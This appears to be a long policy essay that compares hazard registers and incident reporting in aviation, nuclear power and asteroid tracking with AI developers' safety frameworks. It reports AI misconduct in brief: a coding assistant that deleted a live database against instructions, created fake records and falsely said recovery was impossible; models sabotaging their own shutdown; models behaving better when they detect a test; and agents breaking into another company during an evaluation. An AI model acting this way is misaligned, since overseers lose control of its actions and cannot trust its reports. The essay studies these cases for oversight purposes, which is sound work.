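### Nimrod: finished with hazards still open

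On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan. All 14 people aboard died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto an exposed hot pipe. He had led the official 2009 review of the loss, which focused on the aircraft's safety case.

BAE Systems prepared that safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Nimrod had been flying for more than thirty years by then, and most people already thought the design was safe. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified".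 Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups.

At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's project team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. Either could have asked how many entries were still open. If the handover form had required that number, the question could not have been missed. The document looked finished although two-fifths of its hazards were open, which fits well with some scholars' view that safety paperwork often serves mainly to reassure the people who commission it.

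The assessors had also underestimated how often the conditions for a fire would occur together. The RAF's board of inquiry reported in 2007 that the safety case had rated fuel leaks "improbable", which it defined as happening to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. Fault reports from 1983 to 2006 showed an average of about 40 leaks a year. A quick comparison of the entry with the maintenance records could have revealed the error. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, which Aerossurance describes as a missed "wake up call". Under the American rule on new evidence, the related risks would have had to be accepted again after such a rupture.

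The two disasters call for different checks. On Challenger, staff closed an entry while engineers were still working on the problem, so a closure needs proof that the work is finished. On Nimrod, the entries correctly showed that nobody had dealt with many of the hazards, but people declared the project complete anyway. To prevent this, nobody should be able to sign off a project until every open entry has been closed or accepted by a named person.

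### An earthquake question that took more than fourteen years

A hazard can also stay open for a long time for good reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a Generic Issues Program for safety questions that affect more than one plant. Its staff screen each proposal, assess the risk, and pass the issue to the office that can change the rules or require repairs. The programme accepts only issues that are well defined, discrete and technical, and whose importance staff can estimate. Loss of control over an AI system would be hard to define that narrowly, and its importance would be hard to estimate.

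Generic Issue 199 began in May 2005. New research suggested that strong earthquake shaking was more likely at some sites in the central and eastern United States than engineers had assumed when they designed the reactors there. The staff finished screening by early 2008 and published a risk assessment in 2010. They concluded the plants could safely keep running, but that some needed a closer look.

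In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. That August a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its designers had allowed for. Both reactors shut down safely, and they restarted in November after inspections found no serious damage. In March 2012 the NRC told every plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards, and it moved Issue 199 and a separate issue on floods from failed dams into that effort. Plants in the region sent in new earthquake estimates in 2014. The last of the detailed risk studies were due at the end of 2019, more than fourteen years after the staff first raised the question.

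The earthquake question took a long time to answer, fourteen years, and the Virginia earthquake struck during that time. However, the NRC did two things that Marshall had failed to do. It published its reasons for letting the plants run while the question was open, so outsiders could disagree with them. It also moved the issue to a programme with more authority to demand answers, whereas Thiokol had proposed dropping the O-ring problem from the tracking system.

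The cases also differ in whether work could continue while a problem was open. At Marshall, an open problem of the worst kind was supposed to stop the next launch, while the NRC let reactors run unless its staff found an immediate danger. Either default can be right, since shutting down dozens of reactors also has drawbacks, but a register should state which one applies. LOC-01 doesn't, so a reader can't tell whether the agent may keep working while the entry is open.

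### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers publicly update the status of asteroid hazards, sometimes daily. Sentry, an automated system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, checks known asteroids for possible collisions with Earth over the next hundred years and lists any it finds in an online table. The Torino scale rates each possible collision from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, based on its probability and energy. A 0 means no likely hazard, and a 10 means a certain collision capable of causing a global catastrophe.

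A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025 that chance passed 1% and the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which means astronomers should pay attention, as should officials if the possible impact is less than a decade away. Only Apophis, which briefly reached level 4 in 2004, has ever rated higher. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, issued a formal notice, as its rules require when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact.

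NASA's estimates then changed as follows.

| Date of estimate | Chance of hitting Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| April 2025 | Effectively zero | 3.8% |
| June 2025 | Effectively zero | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | Effectively zero | Ruled out |

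The Torino rating fell to 0 within a month of reaching 3. Ruling out an impact with the Moon took longer, because the asteroid had moved out of range of almost every telescope. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026, and NASA then calculated that it would miss the Moon by about 21,000 km.

The rise from 1.3% to 3.1% was mostly a result of better measurement, though it looked like a worsening danger to people following the news. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere on a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1.3% of that line. New observations cut the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, Earth now covers 3.2%. Further observations cut the line to 100,000 km, and if Earth is no longer on it, the chance of impact drops to zero. Real calculations weight some positions more than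 others and include the pull of gravity, but the pattern is the same. At 3.1%, there was still about a 97% chance that later observations would reduce the figure to zero.

A closed entry can leave out a related hazard. The Torino scale covers only collisions with Earth, so asteroid 2024 YR4 was rated 0 while its chance of hitting the Moon was still climbing. Some researchers calculated that debris from a lunar impact could endanger satellites. The 0 rating was correct for Earth, but satellite operators needed a separate entry for the risk from a lunar impact.

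### Why people can trust an asteroid's status

Everyone uses the same model for the calculation, in which gravity and a few smaller forces determine an asteroid's path. The European Space Agency runs its own calculation from the same published observations, and nobody at either agency gains from a low number. When both agencies get similar figures, a software error in one of the calculations is much less likely.

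Astronomers can also measure the same object repeatedly. Observing it doesn't change how it moves, and an observation made in January still helps to fix the orbit in February. An object leaves Sentry's table when the calculation finds no possible impact in the next hundred years, regardless of how long it has been listed. Apophis stayed on the table from 2004 until 2021, when radar measurements ruled out the last possible impact. NASA keeps a public list of the objects it has removed.

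AI has no equivalent of the shared model. Two experts can read the same test results and disagree about the chance of losing control by a factor of a thousand, and they have no equation they can use to check who is wrong. AI models are tested repeatedly, but they often change between tests because developers retrain them and attach new tools. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. When AI developers declare that a model has or hasn't reached a dangerous level of ability, they are setting the status of a product they want to sell.

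A removal rule is probably the easiest of these to supply. The developer could close LOC-01 for a model after retiring it, deleting every copy, and having an outsider check. It could never do so if it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because strangers would hold copies. For any model still in use, the developer could at most enter "accepted", with an expiry date.

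### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the United States, has tried to build a public status scale for AI. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to watch for attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs, such as troop movements, would suggest that an attack was coming. They call these signs indicators, and evidence that one of them has appeared is called an indication.

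The report has seven indicators for loss of control. Five are fairly self-explanatory: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing an aim that matched the intended one only during training. In one experiment, a program learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. The seventh indicator, drift, is a gradual loss of good behaviour after release. Six warning levels describe how far the indications have spread.

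| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
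| 5 | Control fundamentally lost, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

This does part of what the Torino scale does. Officials, journalists and engineers could all use the same number, and most of the criteria refer to observed behaviour, so nobody has to guess the probability of a catastrophe first. Separating tests from real use also helps. A minister who saw Level 2 would know that something had happened outside a laboratory, or that several studies had found the same thing.

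Three careful assessors could apply the scale to the same case and choose three different levels. One of the report's own examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, while its instructions forbade any changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. They also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), which is more than level 3 requires. The assistant concealed its actions and did measurable damage, both of which appear in the criteria for level 4. However, the table's punctuation and its "and/or" leave it unclear whether a case must meet all four of those criteria or only one.

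Measurement is also difficult. The report cites experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that checked whether a model would let its computer shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still did it. Unless everyone uses the same instructions, a change in the number of sabotaged runs may reflect a change in the wording.

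The scale also has no rule for lowering the level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no period after which old incidents stop counting, and no way to show that a developer has corrected a behaviour. If old incidents count forever, the level can only rise, but if each assessor decides when to stop counting them, it can fall without any improvement in the systems. The criteria don't account for the number of systems in use either, so ten incidents among a thousand agents count the same as ten among a hundred million.

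Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies today because that was beyond the scope of their research. Sentry, by contrast, is useful because it publishes an answer that people can check against what happens next. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that developers may already have deployed dangerous systems widely by level 4, and that such systems can act faster than people can respond. If the level rose only after harm had spread, emergency planners would learn of it too late to take some of the most important measures.

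The Institute could fix these faults. It could publish the level it would assign to each of its own examples, which would settle how the criteria combine. It could count incidents per million hours of use over the previous twelve months, and lower the level only after independent testers repeat the original test and fail to reproduce the behaviour. It could also attach an action to each level, as the asteroid network does when a probability passes 1%. At level 3, for instance, a developer might have to reopen every accepted entry that relied on the failed safeguard.

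## Capability thresholds and risk reports kept by AI developers

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, most of which work like a very short hazard register. A framework lists a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each. The developer says it will apply stronger safeguards to a model that reaches a threshold. It tests new models against the thresholds and records the results. Each result works as a status field, because the model's safeguards depend on it.

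### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for a hazard only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Some other abilities go on a second list of "research categories", which have no thresholds yet. These include several that could contribute to loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself and to hide what it can do. A company that has to test a model before a launch date needs to be able to measure the hazards it tests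 for, but hazards it can't measure may be just as dangerous.

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it dropped the category for not fitting the criteria. In the first version of the framework, a model reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that much of the response has to come from society but argued that OpenAI should still track the danger. A hazard register should have listed the risk as "transferred", since nobody had shown that models had become less persuasive.

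### How Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways to reach that level. A model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

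The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security rules. It also set up monitors to read Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training. The monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

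On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI had started the stricter controls 25 days earlier because it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. By contrast, an unknown answer on Canada's assessment form lowers the score.

Outsiders had less opportunity to check the finding. OpenAI promised to test Astra with government agencies and with safety organisations that it chose itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that determinations "may be reviewed" inside the company with a Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. If the review is optional, a reader can't tell which determinations were reviewed.

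A model can also do damage without reaching Critical. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. The threshold measures what a model can do, but the break-in also depended on what the agents could reach and what they tried to do. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training systems off from the live internet, which would make sense at any capability level.

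### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has four main entries. CB-1 and CB-2 are the two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Hazard | Threshold, in short | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use them | Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections |
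| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team could use the model in place of scarce, world-class specialists | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage by the model could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
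| Automated research | The model could replace all the company's researchers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, obtain outside review |

The ASL-3 protections include filters on dangerous questions, access controls, rewards for people who find ways to bypass the filters, and measures against theft of the model. The third entry resembles LOC-01 because it covers an AI system with wide access and some capacity for deception.

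Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with the reasoning behind these entries. For each hazard, the company must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic needs approval for the report from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members, only if its case relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway.

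Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. In a section on limitations, Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, citing recent cyber incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Revising an entry after an incident is good practice, but the two labels, like the bands on a risk matrix, don't show how much the risk grew.

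When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it treated the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Reaching CB-1 required the ASL-3 protections. The CB-2 finding is harder to test because that threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Testers can ask a model questions that only a few specialists could answer, but they can't let a well-funded team try to build such a weapon with the model's help.

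A different finding on CB-2 would have had a limited effect, because under Anthropic's own plan, crossing that threshold mostly extends existing protections to more uses. A much stricter standard, which would stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing the model, is only an industry-wide recommendation. The policy requires outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but the policy did not require anyone outside Anthropic to check the CB-2 finding.

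### The automated research threshold

The fourth entry has been the hardest to maintain. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

The current version of the threshold can be met by doubling the rate of progress, meaning two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must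 also be plausible that automation caused much of the change. Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

In November 2026 the status changed in just over a week. The sources are Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, a system card, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filings and the card.

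| Date | Document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Stock-market filing | Anthropic may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress |

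As Zinner points out, the last two findings can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. A register with one status field couldn't record both, so it would need an entry for each model and another for the company.

Meeting the threshold triggers the measures in the table's last row. Anthropic had already completed one related goal, which was to build an internal method that found ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and records that the goal was completed on 6 October and removed from the list on 19 October, with the original wording kept. This record resembles a well-kept closed entry in a hazard register, although Anthropic judged its own success.

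The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in limited cases. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when every competitor that will soon have a similar model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic has nevertheless delayed the training of new frontier models by six weeks and will decide in January whether to extend the delay, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay wasn't related to any incident.

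METR had far more access than most outside reviewers, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so the range extends both below and above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but a careful reader could disagree.

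METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and a second reviewer with the same access would help.

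### The Model Report in Europe

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models are legally required to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code requires a framework for the company and a Model Report for each model it covers.

A Model Report describes the model, its intended behavior, the risks examined, the test results and the safeguards. It includes any reports by outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using such evaluators. The developer must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. LOC-01 has no field for such conditions, although any acceptance of its risk would also lapse when the agent or its access changed.

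The report is due when the model goes on the market. The developer must update it if it learns anything that seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Incident reporting is a separate duty.

The main reader is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get a summary, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside scientists still have little to examine. Officials can see material that readers of Anthropic's reports can't, but the AI Office needs enough specialists to question it.

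Some developers now keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions. Two documents can easily become inconsistent, particularly as OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

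*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) is from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management. It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores is published with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

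Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

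The score a company could reach by combining all companies' best practices is more useful than the median score. A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk, which only Anthropic had clearly done. Copying would improve its analysis much less, because the combined best practices score only 28% in that area.

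Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown hazards. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable meaning. Safeguards against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research not yet done.

Stelling and colleagues based their scores on whether a commitment appeared in writing, not on its quality or whether the company kept it. Their benchmark came from earlier work led by one of them, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The study also came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But a low score on risk tolerance is hard to dismiss, because readers can check for themselves whether the figure is missing.

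### Do thresholds imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing in their own names, offer a harsher critique in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous. They examined five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat everything else as negligible without showing why.

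Under one proposal, each developer would estimate its chances of overlooking a dangerous ability, failing to detect one, and lacking an adequate safeguard, as well as the total remaining risk. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of listing a given dangerous ability, a 90% chance of detecting it in a model if it's on the list, and a 90% chance of containing it once detected. The chance that all three steps work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of such abilities would get through even though each step is fairly reliable.

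Collman and colleagues also object to frameworks that treat a test result as a fact about the model, because a test shows only the minimum a model can do, and someone may later get it to do more. They use persuasion as another example, on which Anthropic's 2025 policy was inconsistent. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it wasn't well enough understood, yet promised in the same policy to make a convincing case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk.

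Some of the critique is out of date, since Anthropic now reports on remaining risk and lists weaknesses in its own argument. Collman and colleagues also hold themselves to a lower standard, arguing that nobody should need a formal risk assessment to see that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Their central request is still fair, because rough estimates would let outsiders see which assumption affects the conclusion most.

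Developers have practical reasons to use thresholds. A team can test now whether a model writes working cyber attacks, but it can't test how likely somebody is to use the model to cause a catastrophe. Thresholds also let a company agree on its response before a valuable product is waiting for release, and avoid expensive controls on weaker models. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide to planning for abilities before they arrive. Astra is good evidence that this helps, because OpenAI had a written definition to test against and changed its controls before the tests were complete. A threshold can be a good trigger for precautions without being a good estimate of the total risk, so a developer should record both the threshold and a risk estimate.

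### When the commitments change

An entry is useful over time only if readers know what each status commits the company to do. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and one of more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

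Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is plausible, but every developer can make it about the others. In a list of complaints that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. That is true, but it also means the old commitment was weaker than many readers thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on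 AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

Anthropic also redefined the automated research threshold in April and July 2026 and the CB-2 threshold in May. Under the July wording, steady progress doesn't count as crossing the automated research threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue. The new wording took effect only a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR reviewed.

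Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its threshold definitions, which is better than leaving readers to compare editions. When a definition changes, it could also assess the current model under both the old and new wording. If the results differed, readers would know that the model's status had changed because of the new wording rather than a change in the model.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared standards to deal with the competitive pressure. Every developer would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's leaders haven't settled who would enforce the limits. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes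 that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

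## Incident forms that record cause and corrective action

Developers set capability thresholds before anything goes wrong. After an incident, a form is most useful when the person filling it in has to explain the cause and change something. A cause-and-action form follows a five-step loop, shown here for the workshop with the sharp steel panels.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A worker cuts her hand while unloading panels |
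| Immediate cause | Her bare hand slid along an unguarded edge |
| Root cause | The purchasing office chooses panels by price, and nobody tells it which edges are dangerous |
| Corrective action | A safety engineer approves the specification before every order |
| Check | Someone inspects deliveries and counts hand injuries for six months |

A manager who stops at the immediate cause will hand out gloves, and the next delivery will have the same sharp edges. But the search for deeper causes could go on indefinitely, from the purchasing office's tight budget to whoever set that budget. An investigator can sensibly stop at a cause that the organisation can change and whose removal would prevent a group of similar accidents. This check is easy to skip because the form looks complete once it lists an action.

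### Nuclear plants and the Licensee Event Report

American nuclear plants have used such a form since 1984. The company that runs a reactor must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a Licensee Event Report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event, and must also phone the commission within hours if the event is urgent. The report describes the event, the cause of each equipment failure or human error if known, the consequences for safety, and earlier similar events at the plant. It also lists the corrective actions the company plans, including those meant to make a repeat less likely. The commission publishes the reports.

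A company must report a shutdown that its operating limits required, an emergency system that started up, or a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if no one was hurt. An engineer can usually establish these facts quickly, without judging how close the plant came to disaster.

The commission's analysts search the reports for precursors, events that brought a plant closer to damaging its reactor core. For each candidate, they calculate how likely core damage was given what had gone wrong, and they generally count it as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million. Several decades of reports also show how often pumps, valves and generators fail, which helps other plants more than a single report of a stuck valve would.

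In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, far higher than for a typical precursor. For years, rust and boric acid had been clogging air filters in the reactor building, at times so quickly that staff changed them every day or two. Staff kept changing the filters without finding out where the rust came from, and an event report could not help until someone recognised the problem as an event.

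### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so reports go to NASA instead. Pilots, controllers and mechanics submit them voluntarily, and NASA staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

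NASA has received roughly two million reports and issued thousands of hazard alerts. Because reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify most reports, analysts can't use them to calculate accident rates. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or pilots there may just have started reporting more. The reports are much more useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to put on a form.

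### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

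1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

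SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

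Under these definitions, stealing a frontier model's weights would not be reportable on its own. The law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees are protected.

The Office's form must have four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law requires no field for the cause, the corrective action or a check that the action worked, so a Californian report is closer to a notice than to a Licensee Event Report.

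Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to one confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also submit there.

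California's public records law doesn't apply to either kind of document. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the Office to publish the report, although reports to the Legislature are normally public. Only a few companies train models this large, so the Office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous.

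### Europe, New York and the OECD

The European Code of Practice, which requires the Model Report, also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer that signs the Code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Of the AI rules, the Code comes closest to the nuclear form, with fields that include the chain of events, the response, a root cause analysis, and any related pattern of near misses.

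New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically. New York will therefore receive earlier reports of the same narrow set of events.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Main fields | Recipient | Publicity |
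|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rule | Listed events and conditions, with or without harm | 60 days, plus a call within hours if urgent | Event, causes, safety consequences, earlier events, corrective actions | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Public |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, why it qualifies, description, internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, with a combined yearly report from 2027 |
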